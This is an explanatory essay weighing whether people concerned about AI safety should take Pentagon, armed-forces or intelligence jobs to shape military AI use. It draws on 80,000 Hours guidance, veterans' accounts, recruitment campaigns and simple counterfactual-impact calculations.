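# Whether people entering AI safety should take military or intelligence jobs to steer military AI use

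## The jobs, the institutions and what steering means

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, plan operations, suggest targets and guide drones. AI safety is the field that tries to prevent serious harm from AI systems. Some people entering it have considered working inside a defence ministry, an armed force or an intelligence agency, hoping to limit the worst military uses of AI. Steering here means changing what a military does with AI through rules, purchasing, testing, legal advice or norms. An insider is anyone, uniformed or civilian, who serves in or works for such a body.

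People usually face this choice when they get a particular job offer. Suppose the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration has also called the Department of War since September 2025) offers a two-year post to a machine-learning engineer who worries about AI, or a policy job to a former army officer with the same worry. Both need to know what they could change in the job, and the job title is a poor guide. The engineer could spend the two years on supply software or on software that ranks targets. There is plenty of both kinds of work. *The US AI policy landscape*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that US departments spent about $11 billion on autonomous military applications in 2024.

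### The harms at issue

The most immediate worry is mistaken or unlawful targeting. Software that marks a person or a building as a target can be wrong, and a hurried operator may approve its suggestion without checking, a habit called automation bias. Even if the system is perfectly accurate, a commander can use it to carry out a strike that the laws of war forbid.

Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated, raise a separate problem. The fear is that the person who launches one can't foresee what it will hit, or can't call it back. People disagree about how much human control is enough.

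Another risk is escalation. If two rival forces both let software make fast decisions, a clash between them could grow before any commander understands what started it. The risk is gravest in nuclear command, the systems that warn of an attack, inform leaders and carry their orders. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false. An AI system that gave a president a confident but wrong assessment could do terrible damage even if a human made the final decision.

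Mass surveillance is the last of the main harms. Searching and linking records on a whole population used to take more analysts than any agency had, and AI removes much of that limit. The Peace Economy Project's *Military AI Is Getting a New Recruitment Pipeline*, a protest against the Pentagon's hiring of engineers, adds that tools built for war often end up being used in policing and immigration enforcement.

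Different offices handle these harms, so the job someone takes largely determines which ones they can work on. Few posts involve nuclear command, for example, and a general AI engineering job is unlikely to be one of them.

### What each job can decide

80,000 Hours distinguishes formal powers, such as the legal authority to fund a programme or issue a rule, from informal ones, such as setting an agenda or winning an argument. Most defence jobs carry little formal power, and how much informal power they carry depends on the office and the person.

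| Job | What the holder can decide | Where that power stops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uniformed officer | How a unit trains with a system; in command, whether and how to use it | Orders from above; postings change every few years |
| Military lawyer | Whether to advise that a weapon or a strike is lawful | The commander takes the decision |
| Career civil servant | The wording of a draft policy; how an office carries out a rule | Seniors sign it, and can rewrite it |
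| Political appointee | Priorities, approvals, exceptions to policy | Serves at the president's pleasure |
| Research programme manager | Which technical problem to fund, and which teams | The armed services choose whether to buy the result |
| Tester | What to try to break, and what to report | Leaders can field a system despite a bad report |
| Contracting officer | Whether to sign, change or end a contract | Others decide what the military needs |
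| Intelligence analyst | What the evidence supports | Does not set policy |
| Fellow | Whatever the host office hands over | A year or two, usually with no authority of their own |
| Staff at a government-funded research centre | The findings of a study, the design of a test method | The sponsoring agency picks the questions and can ignore the answers |

A drone that finds and attacks vehicles by itself shows how these jobs fit together. A research programme manager funds the early work on recognising vehicles. Officers in one of the services write the requirements, which may or may not include a limit on how often the drone can mistake a bus for a troop carrier. A contracting officer turns the requirements into a contract with a company. Lawyers review the weapon, testers try it against decoys and in bad weather, and senior officials decide whether it meets Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's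 policy on autonomy in weapons. Finally, a commander decides whether to launch it on a given day. The steps from stating the need to accepting the finished product are called procurement.

Almost no one in the process can stop the drone alone, but several people can delay it or attach conditions, which are generally easier to add early. If the requirement sets a maximum error rate, the company has to meet it and the tester can measure against it. Without one, a tester who thinks the drone makes too many mistakes has no agreed standard to judge it by. A contract can also limit how the drone is used, though the Pentagon may refuse such limits, as it did in its 2026 dispute with the AI company Anthropic.

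The value of taking a job depends on counterfactual impact, which is the difference a person makes compared with whoever would otherwise have held the post. A tester who finds a fault that any competent tester would have found has changed very little. But a tester who knows how machine-learning systems fail on unfamiliar data might catch something that a colleague trained on radar or engines would miss. Impact therefore depends on the applicant as well as the post's formal authority, and the same job can be a good bet for one person and close to worthless for another.

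### Appointees, career staff and clearances

The White House chooses political appointees, who shape strategy and leave with the administration or earlier. Career civil servants stay from one president to the next and mostly carry out policy. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* rates the appointee jobs as more influential but says they almost always require ties to the party in power. It generally advises against a low-level civil service job as a first step into AI policy, because promotion to a senior role takes so long. The guide lists the Pentagon among the departments most relevant to AI, but warns of "significant potential for harm" and says it has not recommended many roles there.

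Newcomers may struggle to gain influence because the most influential jobs are partisan and short, while the secure ones take years to become influential. Fellowships can help by placing people in government offices for a limited term, and 80,000 Hours points out that they can bypass much of the slow standard hiring process. They also build career capital, meaning the skills, contacts, credentials and reputation that give people more influence in later jobs.

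Many of these jobs require a security clearance, which is official permission to see classified information, granted after a background investigation. The main American levels are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. An agency or a contractor has to sponsor the candidate for a specific job, so people can't apply for a clearance on their own. Investigators look at finances, foreign contacts and drug use, and current marijuana use generally disqualifies a candidate, even in states that have legalised it. The process can take from months to more than a year for White House posts. People with clearances must keep classified information secret even after they leave, so someone who resigns in protest can't freely explain why.

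Most federal jobs also require US citizenship. AI safety is an international field, so many people in it are not eligible for US military or intelligence jobs.

### Who handles AI in the Pentagon

The Pentagon set up its central AI office, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), in December 2021 and renamed it the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The change follows a presidential order that tells agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The new name marks no technical advance, and the office's programmes continue, as ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports. They include the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for intelligence and command, and GenAI.mil, which gives military and civilian staff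 access to commercial language models.

An earlier change probably matters more to an applicant. The office used to report directly to the deputy secretary of defense, the department's second-ranking official. In August 2025 it moved under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, Emil Michael, who is also the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Some analysts warned that the move could sideline the office, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026); Andrew Mapes, the office's acting deputy head at the time, replied that it could now work faster. Both could be right, because an office can ship software faster while its staff lose the standing to tell other parts of the department to wait.

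Its instructions favour speed. A January 2026 directive put the office in charge of "eliminating blockers", which Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What to Watch as Pentagon Implements AI, Innovation Reforms* describes as any policies or other barriers to trying out and fielding AI. A rule that requires another round of testing could easily count as a blocker. But someone has to judge which barriers are pointless paperwork and which protect civilians, and a safety-minded insider would want to influence that judgement.

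It has become harder to find out who leads the Pentagon's AI office. Before it was renamed, the office, then called CDAO, listed nine leaders on its website, including a deputy for policy and the director of Maven; the new site lists two. Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who runs Maven, and that an anonymous source told her several other senior posts were empty. Anyone with an offer from the office should ask whom they would work for and whether that person has started.

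Michael's testimony to Congress, *On Science and Technology Posture* (Michael, 2026), lists the other bodies now aligned under him besides this office. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds ambitious research through programme managers who serve limited terms. The Defense Innovation Unit, based in Silicon Valley, brings in commercial technology. The Test Resource Management Center looks after test ranges and equipment.

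Two offices that provide important checks do not report to him. The policy office, which has its own under secretary, handles defence strategy and played a leading role in writing Directive 3000.09. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation judges whether major systems work under realistic conditions, and by law reports to the secretary and to Congress. An engineer who wants to find faults may have more independence in the testing office than in one whose leaders are responsible for rapid delivery.

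Autonomous weapons are also getting their own organisations. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) describes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's order for a single portfolio manager for unmanned systems, reporting directly to the top. On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer to spread autonomous and robotic systems across the forces, as Common Dreams' *'Best Minds'?* reported. In the same speech he said he would cut a fifth of the roughly 800 general and admiral posts. That would leave fewer senior posts for someone who planned to rise slowly through the ranks, but the new command will need people to write its procedures, and the first versions tend to last.

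The UK Ministry of Defence offers different openings. Its Defence AI Centre, set up in 2022, promotes the use of AI across the forces, and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory does research and advises on testing. A ministry directive of November 2024, JSP 936, makes senior officers answerable for the responsible use of AI in their parts of the organisation, so steering AI use is a formal duty of some posts. British civil servants are politically neutral up to the highest grades, and ministers appoint only a few special advisers. Career officials can therefore rise further than in Washington, but outsiders have fewer ways to enter near the top. Vetting works much as it does in the United States and often requires several years' residence. The ministry began reorganising its procurement in 2025, so some of these posts may since have moved.

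### The War Force drive

In June 2026 the Pentagon and the federal Office of Personnel Management (OPM) opened a recruitment campaign called War Force. They wanted engineers with experience deploying frontier AI (the most capable current models), machine learning, automation and data systems, according to OPM's *War Force to Recruit Top Engineers to Enhance American Military Technological Dominance*. Recruits would embed "down to the unit level" and help produce "a more lethal United States military". Applicants had to be US citizens and eligible for a Secret or Top Secret clearance.

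The terms were good by government standards. MeriTalk's *Pentagon, OPM Launch War Force Initiative to Recruit Tech Talent* (2026) reported salaries of $125,776 to $197,200 a year for two years, with a possible extension to four. Most of the jobs were in Washington. OPM first set a deadline of 10 July but seems to have extended it by a week, since Military Times' *Pentagon launches 'War Force' campaign in push for software engineers* (2026) gave 17 July.

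The listing advertised "unparalleled exposure to policymaking" but did not offer authority over rules. The examples quoted in Defense One's *Pentagon recruiting new tech talent for AI implementation* (2026) were fireside chats with chief executives, networking events and coding certificates. Recruits would have to do any steering through their own technical work. An engineer who fits a language model into a unit's planning software may choose whether the screen shows the model's uncertainty, or whether the system records its suggestions. These choices can directly affect automation bias, and it's plausible that nobody senior ever looks at them.

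The campaign followed heavy staff losses. The Pentagon's civilian workforce fell from 778,188 in December 2024 to 695,248 in January 2026, nearly 11 per cent, and about 7,600 of those who left worked in IT, according to Military Times. A job that a careful recruit turns down may therefore stay vacant, whereas the usual counterfactual reasoning assumes that a less careful engineer would take it. Whether leaving the job vacant is better depends on the project and on whether slower military AI is a good thing.

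Neither OPM nor the Pentagon appears to have published how many people War Force hired. Its parent programme, Tech Force, which recruits early-career technologists across the government, had about 500 engineers at work as it neared its first anniversary, against a goal of 1,000. FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* describes a slow start, with ten people in post in May and about 60 in June. One federal official blamed lengthy onboarding. Another was temporarily put on administrative leave for writing publicly that the legal preference for veterans had made hiring difficult. The Pentagon plans to draw on Tech Force for a new cell that designs long-range targeting and strike processes, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Creates Innovation Cell Focused On Long-Range Kill Chain Solutions*. That could either attract or deter an applicant worried about targeting.

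### Three answers

People who share the worry about military AI give three broad answers to an offer like this. Some would join and stay, because they expect the military to use AI with or without them and think authority goes to people who remain. Others would serve for a fixed term or work close to the military, for instance at a government-funded research centre or on the staff of a congressional armed services committee, so that they keep the freedom to leave and to speak out. A third group would refuse and press for limits from outside, because they think skilled labour strengthens the military whatever the worker intends.

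Part of this disagreement is moral, and evidence from past careers won't resolve that part. A pacifist and a former officer may agree on every fact and still disagree about whether to take these jobs. But much of the disagreement is factual. Have insiders changed rules and purchases in ways that would not have happened anyway, and did the changes survive the next administration? Does more reliable military AI do less harm, or do commanders respond to it by striking more often? What happens to insiders who object?

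Most of the public evidence on these points comes from the United States, with some from the United Kingdom and Israel. Secrecy distorts this evidence in both directions, because an official who talked a general out of a bad purchase may never be able to tell anyone, and neither may one who tried and failed.

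## The case for joining

### Militaries will adopt AI anyway

The case for joining usually starts with a prediction that armed forces will adopt AI whether or not people worried about it work for them. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger and Pentagon official now at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said in a December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours that competition could push them to do so. If one side's machines decide faster, the other side may have to keep up, even if it dislikes the idea and the fast decisions are bad. Since at least the 1980s, some navies and armies have had air defence systems that, once a crew switches them to automatic, shoot down incoming missiles without waiting for a human, who couldn't react in time. Scharre expects machines to take over more of the fighting in a similar way over several decades.

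He doesn't think this settles how militaries will use the machines. Armies that had tanks still had to work out how to use them, and he thinks learning to use a technology has usually mattered more than getting it first. He would accept autonomous weapons in some battlefield settings, but he wants humans to control escalation. A person can follow a vague order to defend themselves without starting a war, and he doubts that an AI system would understand the consequences in the same way. Someone in each military has to decide where to allow autonomy and where to require human control, and people who argue for joining want careful people involved in that decision.

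They also doubt that outsiders can stop the technology altogether. According to Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed him, Scharre thinks a total ban on autonomous weapons is unrealistic given military incentives, and that narrower measures are more promising. In an earlier interview, Carnegie Council's *AI & Warfare*, he pointed out that the UN talks on these weapons require consensus, which is hard to get, while the technology keeps advancing. If treaties come slowly or never, the rules that officials write in each country matter more.

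It is easier to predict that the military will adopt AI than how quickly. Scharre told Carnegie Council in 2024 that, by the best independent estimates, the US military was spending only about 1 per cent of its budget on AI, and that AI was not a priority in practice. The Pentagon's leaders have pushed harder since, but they still need people who can make the technology work. Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* lists human talent as one of four things that decide who leads in AI, along with data, computing hardware and institutions. So a skilled engineer who joins because they think adoption is inevitable may also speed it up. That is a drawback if testers, lawyers and diplomats would have made good use of the extra time.

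### Who drafts the rules, and who carries them out

The next argument is that few people inside government understand AI, so those who do have more influence than their rank suggests. An official responsible for ships, budgets and personnel can't also be an expert on how machine-learning systems fail. 80,000 Hours says decision-makers often defer to experts such as agency employees, so people in fairly junior roles can make a big difference. Its *Working in US AI policy* (2019, revised 2023) passes on stories of staff with science backgrounds who ended up responsible for important issues outside their field, simply because everyone assumed they knew the most about anything technical.

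Scharre's career fits this argument. He worked in the Office of the Secretary of Defense from 2008 to 2013, according to Just Security's page *Paul Scharre*, and led the group that drafted Directive 3000.09.

80,000 Hours also asked federal employees what they had achieved. Most of the mid-level and senior people it spoke to had an example of a large positive impact, such as starting a programme worth tens of millions of dollars or saving hundreds of millions. They said they more often stopped a policy that would have done unintended harm than made something remarkably good happen. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to limit military AI, since much of that work is stopping things. But 80,000 Hours says it could not vet the stories, and claims about stopped policies are particularly hard for anyone else to check.

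In the same article, 80,000 Hours estimates officials' influence by dividing the government's discretionary budget among its staff, which gives about $700,000 a year for each federal employee and $425 million for each political appointee. It treats these figures as an upper bound because the method counts the same money once for an official and again for each boss above them, and it guesses that the method greatly overestimates the influence of junior people. The calculation therefore supports seeking a senior job but is weak evidence that junior experts matter. 80,000 Hours also warns that one official's work usually won't change the outcome of a decision, because so many people have a say in most of them.

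A third argument concerns implementation, which 80,000 Hours thinks is often a bigger bottleneck than coming up with good ideas. Implementation includes getting the details right, handling politics between agencies and drafting language that holds up. Its example is the opioid epidemic. Congress passed major laws in 2016 and 2018, with broad public support for federal action, but deaths kept rising through 2022. The laws mostly dealt with prescriptions, while illegally made fentanyl was driving the increase.

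A rule that a human must approve every strike achieves little if the operator has only a few seconds to decide. Outsiders can campaign for the rule, but someone inside has to design the screens, training and tests that put it into practice.

*The DOD's Hidden Artificial Intelligence Workforce* (Gehlhaus, Hodge et al., 2021) reports interviews with Pentagon staff that support part of this. Staff said that if the formal requirements for a new system don't mention AI, the system won't include it and there won't be money to add it. They were complaining that this kept AI out, but the same process could let a careful official require a safety test.

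Skill at implementation, however, is useful to whoever is in charge. 80,000 Hours warns that officials sometimes have to carry out a senior person's plan despite disagreeing with it. Someone good at getting a testing rule through the bureaucracy would also be good at getting it removed, and might be ordered to do so after the next election.

### Being in place when a crisis comes

Sometimes an event makes politicians briefly willing to act on a problem they had ignored. People in Washington call this a policy window. 80,000 Hours gives the example of the PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Another is the meat safety legislation that followed four months after Upton Sinclair published *The Jungle*, his 1906 novel about the meatpacking industry. Nobody can learn a field and earn officials' trust in six weeks, and a newcomer to defence might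 still be waiting for a security clearance when the window closed. If an autonomous drone destroyed an aid convoy and the defence secretary wanted new rules within a month, people already working in the department would probably write them, especially if they had a draft ready.

I think this is one of the better arguments for joining, but not all the examples support it. The PATRIOT Act vastly expanded government surveillance, so people in place with a plan can use a crisis to create one of the harms that a careful insider wants to prevent. Sinclair, a novelist, helped to open a window from outside government. 80,000 Hours also mentions the biosecurity specialists who became trusted advisers almost overnight when COVID-19 arrived, but it credits their expertise and connections, which people can also build at a think tank.

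Being in the right office at the right time also takes a lot of luck. Gehlhaus and colleagues note that military officers change assignments every two or three years, so an expert on autonomous weapons may be running something unrelated when a crisis comes. 80,000 Hours suggests becoming someone whose opinion officials seek wherever the decision ends up. That makes influence depend less on luck, but it doesn't obviously require a defence job.

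### What service teaches

People who have served say the experience taught them things they couldn't have learned from outside. Scharre told TIME that in Iraq in 2007 he expected a technician in a heavy suit to deal with a roadside bomb, but saw a small robot do it instead. Years later at the Pentagon, one of the first things he explored was using robots to keep troops further from danger.

A US Army lawyer who joined as an officer in 2011 argues in *Military Service as an Option to Build Career Capital* that service helps people see where a policy will fail in practice. She wrote it for the online forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Her example is ammunition. Strict rules for storing and transporting it seem sensible, but they require soldiers with rounds left over at the firing range to count them, box them, tape the boxes and fill in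 forms, so the soldiers fire them all instead. AI rules could have similar effects. If an operator has to write a report each time they reject the software's suggestion, they will probably reject fewer.

She also found that having served gave her enormous credibility. A reader with a military background told her that people assume veterans know everything about defence and foreign policy. Few people have both that credibility and a background in effective altruism. When she wrote, a LinkedIn group for effective altruists with military experience had 11 members.

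Service may give people more credibility on national security than their knowledge justifies. A National Guard veteran replied that the advantage in understanding national security is slim and overrated, and compared it to expecting Peace Corps volunteers to understand development economics. The lawyer agreed. A former Marine wrote that they left after eight years, including 18 months in Afghanistan, because of doubts about effectiveness.

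Service can also change what people care about. The lawyer came to see beauty in hierarchy and nationalism, which she had once found abhorrent. She says she kept her original values and added to them, and that she now gets on better with people who don't share them. That would help anyone who has to persuade military officers. But a recruit who absorbs the culture might also come to accept the harms they joined to prevent, and might not notice the change.

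These arguments support drawing on people who have already served more than they support telling civilians to enlist. 80,000 Hours values existing military experience but advises against joining the military as a way into AI policy, because recruits start with work unrelated to AI and take a long time to rise through the ranks. The lawyer recommends a few years of service for the career capital, but thinks a whole military career is probably the best option for almost no one in her movement.

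### If not you, someone less careful

The last argument is that someone will do the job anyway, so it is better if that person is careful. The lawyer writes that people who believe "it's better that you're in that position than someone else" will probably have few moral problems with military service. A commenter on her essay thinks the chance to make an important decision well, when someone else might have made it badly, probably outweighs the downsides. But this commenter, too, sees career capital as the main reason to join.

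Her own work is the most concrete example. She deployed to Afghanistan twice and gave legal advice on many strikes, both lethal and non-lethal. She didn't find this especially complicated morally, partly because the rules of engagement (the orders governing when troops may use force) were very strict by then, and partly because she saw her role as always to minimise harm. Prosecuting soldiers in her own unit between the two deployments troubled her more.

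Her account shows that someone can work close to the decision to strike and see the job as limiting harm. It doesn't show how much harm she prevented. She doesn't describe a strike that her advice changed, and another Army lawyer would presumably have applied the same strict rules. Most of any reduction in harm may have come from the rules themselves, which would be a reason to take jobs that write them. Her account also isn't about AI. A lawyer who reviews software-generated targets may have less time for each one and know less about where it came from.

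For the replacement argument to work, several things have to be true:

- The military would fill the post anyway, with someone who is less careful in ways that matter for this job.
- The job leaves enough discretion for care to make a difference.
- The applicant stays careful after years in the institution.
- The person who loses out doesn't do the same damage elsewhere, for example at a defence contractor.

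A little algebra shows why the first of these matters so much. Let *p* be the chance that someone else would take the post. Write *A* for the value of what happens if the applicant takes it, *R* if the replacement does and *V* if it stays vacant. Ignoring what the other candidate does elsewhere, the applicant's expected counterfactual impact is:

*p*(*A* − *R*) + (1 − *p*)(*A* − *V*)

In a made-up example, an applicant for a weapons-testing job would find six of a weapon's ten serious faults, a replacement would find five, and no one would find any if the post stayed empty. If a replacement is certain, hiring the applicant means one extra fault is found. If the post has a 10% chance of staying vacant, the expected gain is 1.5 faults, and at 50% it is 3.5. So for jobs that exist to catch problems, the risk of a vacancy can easily matter more than the applicant's advantage over the next candidate.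 The same would be true of an unfilled post in responsible AI, the Pentagon's name for its principles and procedures for lawful, tested and governable AI.

An engineer who takes a job building targeting software could do harm even if they are more careful than any other candidate, because *A* − *V* is negative if the delay from leaving the job vacant would be good.

The people who make this argument don't offer data on how careless the replacement would be. Self-selection could plausibly make a difference, because a recruitment drive that promises a "more lethal" military will attract people who like that idea, and if every worried engineer stays away, the remaining applicants will on average be less worried. But Scharre told 80,000 Hours that senior US officers strongly believe in keeping humans in control, because they have a healthy scepticism about machines that sometimes get things wrong.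 80,000 Hours recommends AI policy careers, but admits that it doesn't know how far concern about AI's long-term effects leads to better decisions than a typical talented official would make.

I suspect the argument works best for people with an unusual skill that the job needs, and that being more worried than the other candidates isn't enough by itself. Some people reject the argument whatever the estimated impact, because they think taking part isn't excused by the fact that someone else would do the job.

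### How scarce are AI skills in the Pentagon?

The replacement argument rests partly on a testable belief that the Pentagon has few people who understand AI. 80,000 Hours reported that senior government staff struggled to find qualified people, and that speakers complained about the shortage at every national security and technology conference it attended. However, Gehlhaus and colleagues, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank, and the research organisation MITRE, concluded that the Pentagon had more AI talent than its leaders realised but was bad at finding and using it.

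Researchers interviewed 31 people across the armed services and the Office of the Secretary of Defense, then examined federal personnel data for 12 civilian occupations likely to include people with AI or related skills. In 2020 these occupations had about 157,000 workers, roughly a fifth of the Pentagon's civilians. The number of computer scientists had grown by 28.7 per cent since 2016, compared with 8.4 per cent for the whole civilian workforce.

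The headline number should be treated with a lot of caution, because the 12 occupations include purchasing, contracting and mechanical engineering, and Gehlhaus and colleagues say they can't tell how many of these people have AI expertise. At the other extreme, they heard that the Marine Corps had only two civilian research scientists who counted as AI experts. They had no comparable public data on people in uniform. They found interviewees through their own contacts and referrals, and asked nearly all of them whether they agreed that the Pentagon had more talent than it realised. Everyone they asked said yes, but the question was leading, so this isn't strong evidence.

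The interviews better explain why the talent stayed hidden. Managers found experts by word of mouth, and some civilians with AI skills didn't know their formal job category. Far more enlisted personnel wanted to use their coding skills than there were places for. If an outsider turns down one of those places, it may therefore go to someone already enlisted who wants it, and nothing in the study suggests that person would be less careful.

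A few people, whom interviewees called "rock stars", did get things changed. They knew AI, had the trust of senior leaders and worked in or close to the offices that set personnel policy, but they were extremely rare. Some of them told Gehlhaus and colleagues that they didn't know what would happen to their projects after they moved on, and other interviewees said that support often ended when a sympathetic leader left.

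So the study weakens the claim that any competent AI engineer is a scarce asset to the Pentagon. It provides much less evidence on whether people who worry about catastrophic failures are scarce, because it measured occupations and skills, not attitudes to risk. 80,000 Hours cares most about this second kind of scarcity. It would like at least 20 senior officials across the government to be familiar with the problems of advanced AI, and estimates that this would take about 200 entrants if each had a one-in-ten chance of reaching a senior post.

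The data also stop in 2020, before language models spread through the department and before its recent staff losses. The study did not cover recruitment. A shortage that was exaggerated in 2021 could be real now, at least in some offices.

Applicants can check some of this by asking how long the post has been empty, whether anyone already in the department applied, and whether the previous holder ever changed a requirement or delayed a system. A testing job that has been vacant for a year is much more likely to be worth taking than one with three qualified internal candidates.

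## The case for serving briefly or working nearby

A middle view is that military experience is valuable, but a long military career may not be a good way to influence AI. On this view, most of the useful lessons and credentials come in the first few years, while authority over policy comes decades later, if at all.

An officer is also less free to leave than a civilian. *Military Service as an Option to Build Career Capital*, written by an Army lawyer, points out that the military chooses an active-duty officer's city, job and boss, and that failing to turn up for work is a federal crime. A civilian engineer who finds out that their planning software will rank targets can resign that week, while an officer with two years left to serve may have to hope for a transfer.

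### What 80,000 Hours warns about

Many people entering AI safety take 80,000 Hours' advice seriously, so its reasons for warning about Pentagon jobs matter. Its 2026 review of US government careers gives no reason specific to the Pentagon.

The review's general reasons apply to any government job: even small federal policies can have large effects, most colleagues won't put AI safety first, and a harmful policy is much harder to reverse than a misguided think tank report. 80,000 Hours also lists ways to do harm by accident, such as tying AI safety to one political camp or giving the impression that someone has the risks under control.

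The review doesn't specify whether the harm at the Pentagon would come from an employee's own mistakes, from orders they had to carry out, or from making the military more capable. The right advice depends on the source. Someone worried about their own mistakes could get more training first, but training wouldn't help someone who thinks a more capable military is the problem.

The warning also covers only the Pentagon. 80,000 Hours lists the intelligence agencies without a similar caution, and recommends the congressional Armed Services Committees, which oversee autonomous weapons and defence purchasing. Its guide, first published in November 2025, named Defense and Commerce as especially promising places to work. A department can be both influential and dangerous, so the warning and the guide don't strictly contradict each other, but someone who read only the warning could come away with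 quite different advice from someone who read only the guide. The warning is a good reason to ask hard questions about a particular post, but it isn't much evidence that Pentagon jobs do harm on balance.

### How slowly officers rise

The Army lawyer objects to a long career mainly because promotion is slow. Even an officer who excels gets promoted at most a year before their peers. She thinks someone who wants a highly influential government position can probably get there faster as a civilian. She also thinks six or eight years of service are probably no more useful than three or four, partly because officers learn so much in junior posts, where they may be in charge of 10 to 35 people from the start.

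Part-time service is another option. American reservists typically train one weekend a month and two weeks a year. One veteran told her that this gives almost all the same benefits as full-time service, but she found that reserve service carried less prestige and didn't immerse her in military culture.

*EA Reflections on my Military Career* (2025) is by a Royal Navy officer who joined with effective altruism in mind and decided to leave after about four years. He had graduated in chemistry during the first COVID lockdown with little work experience, and wanted to learn to manage people and operations. After almost three years of training, he served on an attack submarine and then became an aide to an admiral who ran a directorate of 3,000 people. This let him listen in on very senior discussions early in his career, though his job was to handle the admiral's diary and travel.

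For a while he considered staying for 20 or 30 years. If all went well, he could command a nuclear-armed submarine in his mid-30s, and he hoped to move from there into nuclear policy, as Rear Admiral John Gower had done. Gower had held the UK's senior military post for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, then worked on nuclear policy in Washington. Gower talked him out of the plan when they met in 2023.

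Gower's time in command counted for little when he first moved to the Ministry of Defence in London, where he made the coffee and learned policy from the beginning. His later work in Washington came out of his final post, which he reached after more than 30 years in uniform. He put a submarine captain's chance of reaching that post at 20%. Hard work was necessary but not enough, because a career manager also had to give the officer the right series of assignments.

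That is one man's estimate, passed on by someone he was advising, and it concerns a British nuclear post rather than American AI policy. But Gower had followed the whole career path himself, and he still recommended leaving after submarine command to join the Civil Service. The second-in command of the officer's submarine advised against even pursuing command, because the path to it rewards operational skill and does little for credibility on policy.

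During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the Soviet officer Vasili Arkhipov refused to agree to fire a nuclear torpedo at American ships. As a young man, the British officer imagined doing the same as a submarine captain, a plan he now calls "utterly naïve". British submarines carry nuclear missiles but no nuclear torpedoes, and he doubts that a captain could launch a missile rashly. He would also have to be in command of the right submarine on the right day, when he could easily be ashore with the off-duty crew, still waiting for a command, or already at a desk in London.

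Someone who joins hoping to veto a terrible AI-assisted strike can serve in only one of the hundreds of units where it could happen. A testing standard or a well-designed screen works in all of those units, including ones where nobody on duty shares that person's concern. This favours jobs writing rules or shaping equipment over jobs close to the decision to strike.

Both accounts come from people who had moved on to other work or were about to. Officers who stayed and gained influence may be less likely to write about it on an effective altruism forum. Neither writer regrets joining, though, and the naval officer recommends a short stint mainly to people who, like him, would struggle to get management experience elsewhere. He concedes that bringing AI into the military could have a lot of impact, but expects officers to reach the interesting work only very late in their careers.

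### Jobs near the Pentagon

Careers can advance fastest in Congress. According to 80,000 Hours, a strong performer can go from intern to an influential policy role in two or three years, and most congressional jobs require few formal credentials. People usually get committee jobs after working in the personal office of a member who is active on AI.

The Armed Services Committees draft the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly law that sets defence policy. Stand-alone bills rarely pass, and 80,000 Hours says most policy changes have to be attached to must-pass bills like this one. A committee staffer who wants a reporting requirement for autonomous weapons therefore has a chance each year to insert it. 80,000 Hours also thinks people underrate working for the Appropriations Committees, which control the money.

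These jobs have serious drawbacks. They are almost always partisan, and staff of the minority party have less say. Staff often work more than 60 hours a week, entry-level pay is poor, and an election can end the job. They usually cover a wide range of issues, so someone hired to work on defence might spend little time on AI.

Think tanks give people more time to study a subject, and many of them hire non-citizens. But they are further from decisions, and 80,000 Hours calls their impact "lumpy", meaning occasionally very high and hard to predict. Some of that impact comes from staff who move into government. New administrations recruit from think tanks that share their politics, and junior researchers sometimes follow a boss there.

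A civilian department may suit someone mainly worried about advanced AI in general better than any defence job. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tests the capabilities of American and rival AI systems and is building methods to measure loss-of-control risks. It doesn't decide which targets an Army unit's software may suggest, so it is a weaker fit for people worried about military targeting.

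Fellowships are the most common way to try one of these places without committing to it. Wildeford, in *Now is a great time to get a career in AI policy*, recommends the Horizon Fellowship, which places people in Congress, the executive branch or a Washington think tank for one to two years. It pays $113,000 a year, or $75,000 for junior fellows. Wildeford gives its placement rate as 100%, which measures whether fellows find a host but not what they change once there. People who wanted to start in summer 2026 had to apply by August 2025.

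### A worked comparison

Multiplying four chances gives a rough way to compare these routes:

*chance of reaching the post × chance that a relevant decision comes up during it × chance of changing that decision × chance that the change lasts*

"Changing" a decision here means making it turn out better than it would have with someone else in the post. The table follows three people who start from nothing. Of its inputs, only Gower's 20% comes from anyone's experience, and the rest are assumptions made up for the example.

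| | Long uniformed career | Mid-level civilian post | Congressional committee post |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reaches the post | 5% (assumed 25% chance of submarine command × Gower's 20%) | 50% (assumed) | 20% (assumed) |
| A relevant decision comes up | 50% (assumed) | 60% (assumed) | 60% (assumed) |
| Changes it | 40% (assumed) | 10% (assumed) | 15% (assumed) |
| The change lasts | 50% (assumed) | 40% (assumed) | 70% (assumed) |
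| Result | 0.5% | 1.2% | 1.3% |

Under these assumptions, the admiral has much more power than the civilian over any one decision, and the committee staffer's results last longest because a law is harder to undo than an internal policy. The uniformed career still ranks last because so few people become admirals. The gap between the civilian and the staffer is far too small to be meaningful.

Doubling any one of the four chances doubles the result, so the chance with the widest plausible range affects the result most. For the uniformed career, that is the chance of reaching the post. If the chance of getting a submarine command were 5% instead of 25%, the result would fall to 0.1%, and at 50% it would rise to 1%.

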